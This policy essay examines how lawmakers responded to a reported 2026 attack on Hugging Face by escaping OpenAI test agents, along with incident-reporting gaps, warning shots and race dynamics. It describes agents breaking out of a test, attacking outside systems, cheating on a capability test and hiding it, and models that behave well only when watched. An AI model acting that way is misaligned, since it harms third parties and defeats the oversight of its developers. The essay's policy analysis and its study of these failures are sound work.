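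Some of the delay was deliberate. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act before a six-week election recess (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Jay Obernolte, the Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, still hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined bill could reach the House floor in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

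California's two laws are binding but slow. SB 813 requires a state agency to designate, by 1 January 2028, independent organisations that will assess the risks of new frontier models (the most advanced models). AB 1405 requires the same agency to set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029.

It is too early to conclude that the attack will not lead to a federal law. If Congress took as long as it did to pass OPA 90, it would pass one in December 2027.

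### Laws that came before the attack

Four important AI laws predate the disclosure of the attack. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 also require incident reports. Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028.

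These laws passed without an AI catastrophe, so a disaster isn't always needed to produce rules. But the three states mostly demanded information, which is fairly cheap to provide. A stricter proposal failed in 2024, when California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. Even a modest bill could fail. In February 2026 the White House called a Utah bill "unfixable", and it died in the state senate after passing a House committee without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) notes that the bill required only safety plans, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

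The federal government had also begun to act. In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking developers to submit new models for voluntary review up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), the administration also briefly imposed export controls that made Anthropic withdraw two models from the public. On 14 July, two days before Hugging Face's announcement, the White House set up a clearinghouse for security flaws that AI discovers. The September accord continued the voluntary approach.

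### The four tests

Lawmakers introduced three federal bills within two days of OpenAI's disclosure of the attack, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) calls the attack "the breach behind the bill". But Mark Warner introduced the Senate bill on the day of the disclosure, so he had probably written most of it earlier.

The content of the new rules fits the attack less well. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, companies would have to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown, and companies that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day. But an incident counts only if it happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack on Hugging Face began in a test. The bill also covers only systems that companies offer to others,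 and the operator must have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. OpenAI's prototype was unreleased, so it could not have met the revenue condition.

California's SB 813 has a similar gap, because it covers models that companies put on the market. The FRONTIER Act is a better fit for what happened to Hugging Face, because it would let the commerce secretary suspend the internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Two other bills also fit the incident, because they would let people sue the developers and operators of agents that hack them.

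Much of the FRONTIER Act was written before OpenAI's disclosure. It grew out of a 269-page draft that Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan had published seven weeks earlier, on 4 June. That draft included safety plans, incident reports, audits twice a year and fines of up to $1 million a day. A safety group complained at the time that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The idea of a kill switch was older still, as SB 1047 had included one two years earlier.

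If passed as introduced, the FRONTIER Act might loosen some rules by replacing stricter state laws with a weaker national one. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in audits, incident reporting and risk disclosure. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan's November outline would instead keep the more protective state laws and override only the weaker ones, but that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

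The comparison with similar incidents is the hardest test to apply because there are few of them. In 2025 hackers linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's coding tool to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries. That was arguably more harmful than the attack on Hugging Face, yet it led to no federal safety law either. The July 2026 bills may have had more support because this time the agents attacked without a human telling them to, but with so few cases this is only a guess.

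The attack has so far affected the timing of proposals more than their content, as Birkland would expect. It gave lawmakers a reason to introduce and promote ideas they already had.

### A resignation, data centres and an election

In early September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that the race to build self-improving models could end in human extinction. Within days, Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan safety bill. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that people who knew about the talks said Coxon's resignation was the main motivation for the bill.

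Lawmakers introduced bills in July, before the resignation, so it cannot explain those. It probably explains much of the burst of activity in September, though some lawmakers still pointed to the attacks. Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, who wanted a vote on an older bill to test AI systems, wrote that agents hacking into public websites had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger. Like Upton Sinclair's novel about the meatpacking plants, the resignation drew attention to a danger without being a disaster itself.

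Voters were also angry about data centres, the large buildings that house the computers AI companies use. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, cites an exit poll from the November elections in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Voters also passed more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centres. Because the poll asked about AI and data centres together, it cannot show how many voters cared about rogue agents and how many about their electricity bills. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that deals partly with the energy costs of data centres, while the safety bills remained pending.

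The election first made an AI safety law less likely, then more likely. In September the approaching vote left Congress little time, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, judged the window for action before the election "essentially shut". The Democrats then won both houses, and many of them want binding rules. If the new Congress passes a safety law in 2027, people who list disasters and the laws they produced will probably pair it with the Hugging Face incident, though the change of majority may have mattered more.

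In November, a separate scandal over the chipmaker Nvidia and China led both parties to press for tighter export controls on chips. The Commerce Department also issued an interim rule to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. The rule was a binding federal measure on AI, but it was unrelated to agents escaping from tests.

### What the attack was supposed to teach

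On 16 September, ten House members, three of them Republicans, wrote to their leaders urging Congress to respond to the "warning shots before true catastrophes occur". In the letter, published by Common Dreams, they asked for laws on AI oversight, security and transparency. They were explicitly trying to get tighter rules without a disaster to prompt them. Don Beyer, who led the group, said Congress could not wait for disaster to strike.

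Trump drew the opposite conclusion. He called the warnings about AI a "hoax" and said the country needed no guardrail except a strong and smart president. Johnson argued that Congress was less qualified to write the rules than the people building the technology, and wanted a partnership with the companies. The September accord reflects this view in relying mainly on voluntary measures, such as internal and external auditors, though it leaves room for later regulation.

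Some evidence supports self-policing. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their own incidents, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models before any law required it. But Altman and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, signed the same accord as their competitors, and nothing in it forces any of them to comply. Some senators feared that binding limits would give China the lead.

Hugging Face's chief executive took a position between these two. He wanted consequences for attacks by AI agents and mandatory public reporting of them, but was wary of letting the government switch models off, according to The New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks*. His doubts about that power carry some weight because a rogue model had hit his own company, giving him more reason than most to want a harsh response.

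AI companies may already face consequences under existing law. On 29 September the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. It asked for a court order keeping the company's agents out of other people's systems, but not for money. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the Senate subcommittee that negligence and product-liability claims might also apply. Criminal law is harder to apply because it usually requires proof that a person intended the crime. Ohm therefore wanted lawmakers to consider strict liability when agents cause death, injury or damage to critical infrastructure. Under strict liability, a company must pay even if it was not careless.

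The law professor Kate Klonick (2026) argued in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that self-serving hype steers regulators towards the wrong fixes, and she rejected the idea that the lesson was about AI going rogue. Some facts support her. OpenAI chose to leave safeguards off, and Anthropic's tests were connected to the internet by mistake. A rule about how companies isolate their tests might prevent such accidents more reliably than a government kill switch. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in how people see its models, and a large company can usually afford to comply with new rules more easily than a small one.

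Still, poor test security does not explain everything in Painter's testimony, which describes hundreds of agents coordinating an attack and trying to conceal it. A better barrier might have kept the agents off the internet, but it would not have removed that behaviour. Shipwreck investigators have often made the mistake of addressing the hull but not the conduct of the crew and company. For AI, lawmakers probably need rules for both the test environment and the models.

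### Why the reporting laws missed the attack

An incident-reporting law can give a government early warning only if it covers the right incidents. SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of that office, told a state hearing that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold". LawAI, a legal research institute, considers it "far from clear" whether the attack triggered reporting under the laws of California, New York or Illinois.

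The main obstacle is that most of SB 53's reporting triggers require harm. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) counts only if harm follows. One trigger, a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, does not require harm. Painter's account of agents hiding their cheating seems close to that. But the statute excludes tests designed to provoke deception and requires evidence of a materially greater risk of catastrophe, so a company could argue that it had nothing to report.

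A report might not have reached the public anyway, because California exempts these reports from its public-records law, according to the copy of the statute at CounselStack. Confidentiality can make companies more willing to report, and it keeps security details from other attackers. But a confidential report cannot become a focusing event. The public learned of the attack because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to announce it.

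About a month later, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. If the state extends the law to cover incidents like this one, the attack will have affected the content of a rule as well as its timing.

### Ten incidents and eight criteria

Three months before the attack, Gomez, Harré and colleagues had identified the problem with waiting for harm. Their paper, *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (2026), examines the law as of April 2026 and sets out eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response.

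The criteria form a flowchart. Assessors first ask whether AI helped cause the incident and whether the incident falls within the scope of the rules. They then immediately escalate three kinds of event, even without confirmed harm: a model helping someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of a model's weights, and a developer losing control of a model. For everything else, assessors look for a pattern of related incidents, then consider the type and severity of the harm, whether it crosses borders or is irreversible, and whether the incident was a near miss. They place each incident in one of three groups. "Escalate" means countries must coordinate, "alert" means they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means no international response is needed.

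The researchers worked through ten incidents, most of them real and well documented.

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate (5) | State-backed cyber-espionage; sexual deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; two Russian disinformation campaigns |
| Alert (2) | An exposed database of AI agents' login tokens; a coding agent that publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its work |
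| Discard (3) | An alleged ricin plot with no confirmed role for AI; military targeting; a company's alleged failure to warn police about a user |

A law that applies only after harm is confirmed can miss cases. A developer may see its model help someone with a weapon but never learn what that person did next. The police or a hospital may see the injury without knowing that a model was involved. Gomez and colleagues call this detection asymmetry and add that developers, who see most of the early signs, have the least incentive to report them.

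Harm can also build up from events that each look minor. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour, but no single image would have met a threshold for severe harm. Under SB 53, a catastrophe must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. European financial firms, by contrast, must add together computer failures that share a cause.

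If only harm triggers a report, a regulator can miss many early warnings. Suppose one in 20 failures of control causes reportable harm. On average, the first failure the regulator hears about will be the twentieth, and there is about a 60 per cent chance that the first ten will all go unreported (0.95 to the power of ten). A regulator who also received reports of near misses would hear about the first failure.

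Other fields already act on warning signs before a disaster happens. Under the World Health Organization's rules, a country must report even a single case of smallpox rather than wait for an outbreak. Aviation authorities investigate near misses, and the Seveso III directive is also a precedent for reporting them. Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI rule that required near misses to be reported.

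Reporting everything would not work either. OpenAI has estimated that about 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, so a rule that required a report whenever such harm was present would be triggered all the time. The researchers suggest reporting unusual changes instead, such as a sudden rise above the normal rate. Companies would first have to agree on what to count and then measure it continuously.

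The study is small, and the researchers both wrote the criteria and judged the results. They acknowledge that others might classify the same incidents differently. The attack on Hugging Face would probably have escalated under their rule on loss of control. But they rated the coding agent's case as only an alert, even though that agent had also acted against an outsider without any known instruction. Regulators would need a clearer definition of losing control before they could rely on the criteria.

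### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold can take effect before even a near miss occurs. It imposes duties on a developer once tests show that a model can do something dangerous, such as break into well-protected computers. Many developers have adopted their own thresholds. By September 2026 OpenAI had announced that its new model Astra had reached a critical one.

SB 53 gives such thresholds some legal force, because large developers must publish their safety plans and can face fines over them. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 a watchdog group claimed OpenAI had broken the law when it released its GPT-5.3-Codex model. The dispute was over the company's own capability threshold and did not depend on anyone having been harmed. OpenAI denied the claim, and the state attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

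The FRONTIER Act and the failed Utah bill both use the amount of computing in training as a rough substitute for a model's abilities, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. A regulator can check that figure before the model is finished, but it doesn't measure what the model can do. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act instead lists abilities, including breaking into secured systems and continuing to run when someone tries to shut the model down. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had arguably already shown the first ability.

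Tests of dangerous abilities carry their own risks. OpenAI's agents escaped during one such test, for which the company had turned off safeguards to see what they could do. The agents also cheated on the test and tried to hide it, so the results could have led a company to overestimate or underestimate a model's abilities. California's independent assessors should reduce reliance on developers' own judgment, but they will have to guard against the same kind of cheating.

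## Whether AI rules can wait for a catastrophe

After a shipwreck, governments can write better rules for other ships. The main argument against regulating AI in this way is that a single AI failure might leave nobody able to improve the rules. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out this argument in general form in *Existential Risks* (2002). People usually handle danger by trial and error. They see what goes wrong, limit the damage and do better next time. Bostrom argued that this cannot work for disasters that would end humanity or permanently ruin its future, because people would have no chance to apply what they learned.

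For AI, the argument depends on four claims:

1. People can learn from a disaster only if they survive it and can still act.
2. The first major AI failure could be irreversible, meaning that people could no longer restore what was lost or correct the cause.
3. Smaller failures may not come first, or may not change policy in time.
4. Rules written in advance can be aimed well enough to help.

Someone could agree that waiting for a catastrophe is dangerous and still oppose early rules because they expect those rules to miss their target.

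### What people need in order to learn from a disaster

On 27 January 1967 a fire killed three astronauts in the Apollo 1 capsule during a launch rehearsal. Engineers understood every part of the spacecraft and traced the probable cause to a worn wire beside a leaking coolant pipe, in a cabin full of pure oxygen. Six of the seven later missions that set out to land on the moon succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *Will there be warning shots?*, contrast this with AI, where developers train a model on data and do not design its inner workings piece by piece. When a model misbehaves, they retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, often without finding the cause.

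This is only partly right, but where it holds, even a recoverable AI failure might teach people less than a shipwreck does. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators could read the messages the agents had exchanged and identify the faults in the test environment. They could explain what the agents did much better than they could explain why training had produced agents that would do it.

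*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three permanent losses: extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, and a lasting loss of human influence over the future. In the last case, people might remain alive and even prosperous, but they could no longer correct the systems that ran their societies, so survival alone would not be enough to let them tighten the rules afterwards.

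Sienicki and Sienicki also separate the chance of a catastrophe from the chance that people fail to recover from it. If a catastrophe has a 10 per cent chance of happening, and people would recover nine times out of ten, the risk of permanent loss from a catastrophe is 1 per cent. Permanent loss could also happen without a catastrophe, if people gradually handed over decisions to AI until they could not take them back. Tightening rules after disasters offers no protection against this gradual loss.

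History is a poor guide to the risk of human extinction. Nobody would be left to study an extinction afterward, so the fact that humanity has survived so far is only weak evidence that the risk is low.

### Whether the first major failure could be irreversible

Yudkowsky and Soares expect humanity to get no second chance with superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities in almost every field. They argue that a system able to defeat humanity would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop. They also write that weaker systems might fail in visible ways, but that the damage would not grow in proportion to the danger, since an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet.

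The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the opposite view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect organisations to take decades to adopt AI in their most important work. A system would have to perform reliably in less important jobs before anyone gave it control of something critical, and one that badly misread its instructions would fail in those jobs. People could also limit its access, monitor it and install fail-safes. On this view, most AI failures will be like industrial accidents, which people can see and correct.

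The two sides disagree mainly about whether good behaviour in small jobs predicts good behaviour in large ones. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) describes two models that give identical answers in tests. One follows instructions, while the other follows them only when it infers that someone is watching. Researchers could not tell the two apart by testing behaviour alone, and they could not yet reliably read a model's reasoning from its internal workings.

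The July attack gives some support to each side. The agents tried to hide their cheating, and they reached outside systems even though no company had decided to trust them with important work. But people discovered the attack, and the known damage was small.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, took a position between the two in a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky. He agreed that people must get the first critical attempt right, but he thought earlier failures could still be useful, because researchers can experiment on weaker systems and learn which safety methods work. How much this helps depends on how similar the weaker systems are to the dangerous one.

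Sienicki and Sienicki add that anyone who predicts extinction has to explain how a failure would start, spread, overcome the efforts to stop it, and then leave no way to recover. Evidence for one step is not evidence for the rest. They give no overall probability, and the figures that others offer are opinions. Wasil and colleagues, for example, quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who in 2023 put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe from AI at 10 to 25 per cent.

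Some irreversible steps are much less speculative. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and the company cannot recall the copies. If people later found that the model could help someone make a biological weapon, a new rule would apply only to later models. Publishing the weights removes one of the main ways of correcting a mistake, even though it is not a catastrophe in itself.

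### Whether a warning would come first and change policy

A warning shot is a recoverable AI failure that alarms people enough to change policy before an unrecoverable one happens. In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), Christiano suggested that societies might not manage to respond until they had a clear warning shot. But he also noted that if developers are good at fixing small failures, there may be no medium-sized failure to alarm anyone.

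Some campaigners for a pause in AI development think it is a mistake to count on warning shots. They argue that an event alarms people only if they already know what it would mean, and that most people would at first blame an AI failure on something more familiar, such as faulty equipment. By the time investigators found the cause, the public might have lost interest. The campaigners therefore want to explain the danger before anything happens.

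The history of shipping and industrial rules supports much of this, since disasters changed rules fastest where advocates already had a proposal. But a clear event can matter greatly, as the Exxon Valdez spill did, so preparing for a warning shot makes sense even for people who do not want to rely on one.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect that people would often draw the wrong lesson from a disaster caused by a weaker AI. If a terrorist used AI to start a pandemic, companies might argue that the world urgently needed better AI to defend against the next one. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to COVID-19, when governments did not ban the riskiest research on making viruses more dangerous, even though experts could not rule out that the virus had leaked from a laboratory. Yudkowsky and Soares think the issue may even have become harder to deal with, because it is now more political.

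COVID-19 is a fair warning but not a typical case, because its origin is still disputed. Disasters with a known cause and an obvious remedy have done more to change rules. Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a shock that led to drastic action. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials who already wanted to overthrow Iraq's government took the opportunity to do so, although Iraq was largely unrelated to the attacks. A group with a plan ready can use a shock to carry it out, but the plan may have little to do with what caused the shock.

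### Why competitors might race on after a warning

Even a warning that everyone understood might not slow developers down. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players, such as the United States and China, racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do all human mental work. V is the value of the prize, S the share of it that goes to the player who comes second, and I the cost of deploying. The system is safe with probability p. If it is not, each player loses D. The expected payoffs are:

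- for the player who deploys first: (1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I
- for the player who comes second: SpV − (1 − p)D

A global disaster also hits the player who held back, so the expected loss from disaster, (1 − p)D, is the same in both lines and cancels when a player compares them. Going first is better than coming second whenever V is greater than I ÷ ((1 − 2S)p), regardless of D.

Suppose the winner takes everything (S = 0), the system is 80 per cent likely to be safe, deploying costs 1 and a disaster costs each player 100. Going first is better than coming second if the prize is worth more than 1.25, but it brings an expected net gain only if the prize is worth more than 26.25. Between these values, which Tan calls the "suicide region", both players race even though the winner can expect a net loss. If a warning shot convinced both players that a disaster would cost 1,000, the upper limit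 would rise to 251.25, but the lower one would stay at 1.25, so the players would race exactly as before.

A warning could even speed up the race if each player trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. Suppose a player thinks its own system is 80 per cent likely to be safe and its rival's 79 per cent. If a disaster would mean a loss of 100, deploying before the rival lowers the player's expected loss by 1, which covers the whole cost of deploying. The player would then want to go first however small the prize.

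These results depend on what a player expects to happen if it holds back. Tan assumes that the rival will then deploy, so the comparison leaves out the possibility that neither does. If holding back instead gave a one in ten chance that the rival would hold back too, the size of the disaster would matter again. In the same example, a player would then go first only if the prize were worth more than 3.75, or more than 26.25 if a disaster caused a loss of 1,000.

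Tan acknowledges that a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reached a different result for players who have not yet started to race. These players can settle on mutual restraint if the expected harm from a disaster outweighs the advantage of going first. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 also suggests that a developer will sometimes slow down without a guarantee that its rivals will do the same. Tan's model therefore best describes what happens when nobody expects restraint from anyone else.

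Tan accepts that a warning shot can work if it leads governments to change the payoffs. Governments could make developers deposit money that they would forfeit if they deployed a system without an independent safety certificate, or they could make the winner share the prize. In the example, the second player would need about 49 per cent of the prize before either player would wait as long as their joint interest required. Rivals would find that hard to agree on, especially in the middle of a race.

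### How companies get used to small failures

A series of small failures can also make people less cautious. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, apply an idea that the sociologist Diane Vaughan developed from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. On earlier flights, engineers had found that hot gas was damaging the rubber seals in the booster rockets. Each shuttle came back safely, so managers gradually accepted the damage as normal. The night before Challenger's last launch, engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals fail. By then the engineers had to prove the launch was unsafe, when managers should have had to show it was safe.

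Barkett and colleagues describe four causes of this drift: pressure to produce, false confidence from past success, poor flow of information within the organisation, and outside oversight that loses its independence. They find all four in AI development. For instance, companies compete to release models first, and they largely write and apply their own safety policies. Each release that passes without a disaster makes it harder to argue for stricter tests of the next model.

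The evidence is suggestive at best. Barkett and colleagues chose three well-documented disasters, which can show how the drift works but not how often it ends badly. They accept that the same signs could come from companies that are learning under difficult conditions. They propose looking at what prompts companies to change their safety policies. Companies that revise them after new safety findings are probably learning, while those that loosen them after a competitor's release are probably drifting. Nobody has yet made this comparison systematically.

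### Shipping delays and the pace of AI

The best-known shipping rules took 16 to 26 years to come into full effect. Most of the leading AI companies are not much more than a decade old, according to Barkett and colleagues. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, less than four years before the attack on Hugging Face.

Even the seventeen months that Congress took to pass OPA 90 would be a long time in AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) listed OpenAI's o3 among the leading models of March 2025. Eighteen months later, OpenAI had a model that it considered critically dangerous in the wrong hands because of its hacking ability. If a law drafted for models like o3 had taken as long to pass as OPA 90, it would have applied to this later model instead.

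Some of the delay in making shipping safer would not apply to AI. Replacing the tanker fleet took decades, but a company can change or withdraw a model it hosts within days. Fast AI development also does not necessarily make rules late. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that existing limits may already cover what a new model can do, and that a developer can hold back a model until safeguards are ready. But lawmakers still have to agree on a rule, and the ease of changing software does not speed that up.

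### The case for trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky gave the classic defence of trial and error in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He compared anticipation, which means trying to predict and prevent dangers, with resilience, which means building the ability to cope with whatever happens. He objected to what he called trial without error, the demand that nobody try anything new until it has been proved safe. He argued that people cannot foresee most dangers, so they learn more by taking many small risks and correcting their mistakes. Banning a technology also means losing the safety it might have brought.

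Wildavsky accepted anticipation for dangers that people understand well and can predict with some confidence. Few AI risks meet that standard. Defenders of early rules can reply that his preferred method, trial and error, depends on errors being small and correctable, and they doubt that AI errors will be.

History supports his worry about rules that miss their target. The lifeboat scale that British advisers proposed in 1911 would have suited a ship that sank slowly with help nearby, but not the Titanic. An early AI rule could likewise guard against the wrong danger, and it could make people feel safer than they are.

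Barkett and colleagues cite the social scientist David Collingridge, who argued that a technology is easiest to control before people understand its effects, which happens only once it is in wide use. Early rules are therefore likely to be poorly targeted, and later rules are likely to be hard to impose.

Early AI rules can also draw attention away from existing harms. In *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), Oldenburg and Papyshev compare one manifesto each from people who fear extinction, people who want faster AI progress, and critics of present-day harms such as surveillance and bias. They conclude that all three groups tend to treat the future of AI as fixed, which narrows the choice of policies. One text per group is thin evidence about the groups as a whole. The argument from irreversibility also requires only a real possibility of permanent loss, not a fixed future.

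### How to aim a rule without a disaster

Bommasani and colleagues, whose report California's governor requested in 2024, say that lawmakers can base good policy on modelling, simulations, deliberate attacks on a system and comparisons with other industries, as well as on past accidents. They warn that some AI harms could be irreversible, though experts disagree on how likely such harms are. They also point out that early decisions tend to stick, as happened with the internet. This is a reason to act early, but also to worry about early mistakes. They suggest that lawmakers make it possible to update or replace the thresholds that trigger a rule.

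Wasil and colleagues would require developers to show that their risks are acceptable before they build or release a dangerous system. The regulator would decide which outcomes to prevent and how unlikely they must be. Wasil and colleagues give illustrative limits, including 1 in 100,000 for widespread loss of control over AI and 1 in 1,000 for a severe economic shock. Nuclear reactor designers must similarly show that they expect damage to the core less than once in 10,000 years.

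This approach reduces the need for lawmakers to predict how a disaster would happen, but nobody can yet measure AI risks so precisely. As with autonomous ships, it would take about 300,000 realistic trials without a failure to support a limit of 1 failure in 100,000 trials. A model that could recognise a test might pass every trial even if it were unsafe. A regulator would therefore have to rely on judgment or refuse permission.

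Some lawyers think governments already have a duty to act. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Druzin, Boute and Ramsden base this duty on the right to life and the precautionary principle, which holds that governments should not put off preventing potentially irreversible harm just because the science is uncertain. They admit that the principle's exact legal meaning is still disputed. Even if courts accepted the duty, governments would still have to decide which rule to adopt.

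### The value of keeping options open

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave a more exact reason for caution in 1974. They considered whether to develop wild land when the development could never be undone. If people expect to learn more about the land's value, leaving it wild for now has an extra benefit, which economists call option value, because they can still choose either course later.

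Suppose a new AI system has an 80 per cent chance of bringing a benefit of 10 and a 20 per cent chance of causing a permanent loss of 30. Releasing it now is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average. If the developer could learn from a year of research whether the system is safe, waiting and releasing it only in the good case would be worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average. Waiting is better as long as a year's delay reduces that value by less than 6.

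If people could correct the failure quickly, so that the loss was 2 instead of 30, releasing the system now would be worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 2 = 7.6. Waiting would then be better only if the delay reduced the value by less than 0.4. The case for delay in this example comes almost entirely from the loss being large and permanent.

Option value is a reply to Wildavsky only if people can learn something while they wait. If they can find out whether a system is safe only by releasing it, they lose money by waiting a year and learn nothing. Tan assumes that the chance of a safe system rises steadily with time spent on safety research, which is plausible but far from certain.

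Delay can also do permanent harm. Tan describes the harm from delay as recoverable and finite, but patients can die waiting for a medicine that AI could have helped to find. Governments also seldom loosen safety rules, so a rule can be hard to undo. These losses are usually smaller than the permanent loss of humanity's future, but they are still drawbacks of caution.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented to illustrate the argument. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of a major AI failure each year, good rules cut it to 1 per cent, and one failure in five is irreversible. The table shows what happens over 30 years under different policies. The last column assumes instead that people can recover from every failure.

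| Policy | Yearly chance of a major failure | Chance of an irreversible loss | Average number of failures if all are recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never tighten the rules | 5% | 26% | 1.5 |
| Tighten after the first failure | 5%, then 1% | 18% | 0.9 |
| Adopt good rules at the start | 1% | 6% | 0.3 |
| Adopt weak rules at the start and never improve them | 4% | 21% | 1.2 |
| Adopt weak rules at the start and improve them after the first failure | 4%, then 1% | 16% | 0.8 |

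If governments wait for the first failure before regulating, there is a 21.5 per cent chance (0.95 to the power of 30) that none happens in 30 years. There is a further 60.6 per cent chance that the first failure is recoverable and no irreversible one follows. That leaves about an 18 per cent chance of an irreversible failure. Almost 16 points of this is the chance that the first failure is irreversible, which even perfect rules adopted afterwards could not reduce.

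In this example, weak early rules that nobody improves do worse than waiting, because governments that wait learn from the first failure how to write good rules. Early rules that are never improved would have to bring the yearly chance of failure below about 3.3 per cent to do better than waiting. Weak early rules do slightly better than waiting if governments improve them after a failure.

If people can recover from every failure, waiting still leads to more failures than adopting good rules at the start, about 0.9 on average compared with 0.3. But in that case, waiting is reasonable if the burden of good rules outweighs the harm from the 0.6 failures they prevent. Shipping was in roughly this position.

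The example assumes that good rules take effect as soon as the first failure is over, which understates the risk of waiting. With a delay of ten years, the chance of an irreversible loss rises from 18 to 22 per cent. With a delay of twenty years, about as long as it took to bring a SOLAS convention into general force after the Titanic sank, it rises to 25 per cent, which is hardly better than never tightening the rules.

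These risks depend heavily on what share of failures are irreversible, which nobody knows. If it were one in a hundred, waiting would carry a risk of about 0.9 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent under good early rules. People who agree with Narayanan and Kapoor would probably put the share even lower. Yudkowsky and Soares would put it much higher for superintelligence, and would doubt that any rule short of a ban could reduce the risk that much.

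### Red lines and near misses

Under a middle position, governments would set red lines, limits that developers must not cross, for irreversible harms. For other harms, they would tighten rules step by step after near misses instead of waiting for disasters.

Red lines for AI already have some support. In March 2024 a group of leading scientists, including researchers from China and Western countries, agreed in Beijing that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power improperly, help people make weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own or deceive its developers about its abilities. The European Union's AI Act bans certain uses, though Druzin and colleagues note that it does not directly address extinction.

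Writing a short list of red lines takes less foresight than writing a full set of rules. Lawmakers can see that a self-copying system would be hard to recall even if they do not know how it would cause harm. A narrow ban also leaves most uses of AI open to trial and error.

Tightening AI rules in response to failures would depend on near misses being much more common than disasters. In the worked example, suppose a near miss happens in 20 per cent of years, and governments adopt good rules after the first near miss or recoverable failure. The chance of an irreversible loss then falls from 18 per cent to about 9 per cent, not far above the 6 per cent chance if good rules are in place from the start. If governments respond to only one near miss in four, the chance is about 13 per cent.

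Governments would need to hear about near misses, but current reporting laws largely fail to ensure that they do. Barkett and colleagues recommend a system like the one in American aviation, where people can report safety problems anonymously and without blame. They also want investigators who are independent of the industry and its regulator, and who publish their findings.

The Challenger disaster raises a serious objection to this plan, because NASA knew about its near misses and became less careful as they accumulated. A law could guard against this by fixing the response in advance. For example, it could require a developer to stop using a model after a loss of control until outside investigators allow its use again. That would make it harder to treat an incident as routine because earlier ones did no harm.

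Some near misses that trigger an automatic response will be false alarms, and rules that tighten easily but seldom loosen could eventually block useful and safe systems. Wildavsky's followers would have good reason to object to such rules. Lawmakers could give each new restriction an expiry date, so that regulators would have to justify keeping it.

Red lines are also hard to apply. Someone has to decide whether a model that copies itself inside a test has crossed one, and companies have a strong interest in saying that it has not. Governments may also misjudge in advance which failures are recoverable, and so leave an irreversible one to the slower system.

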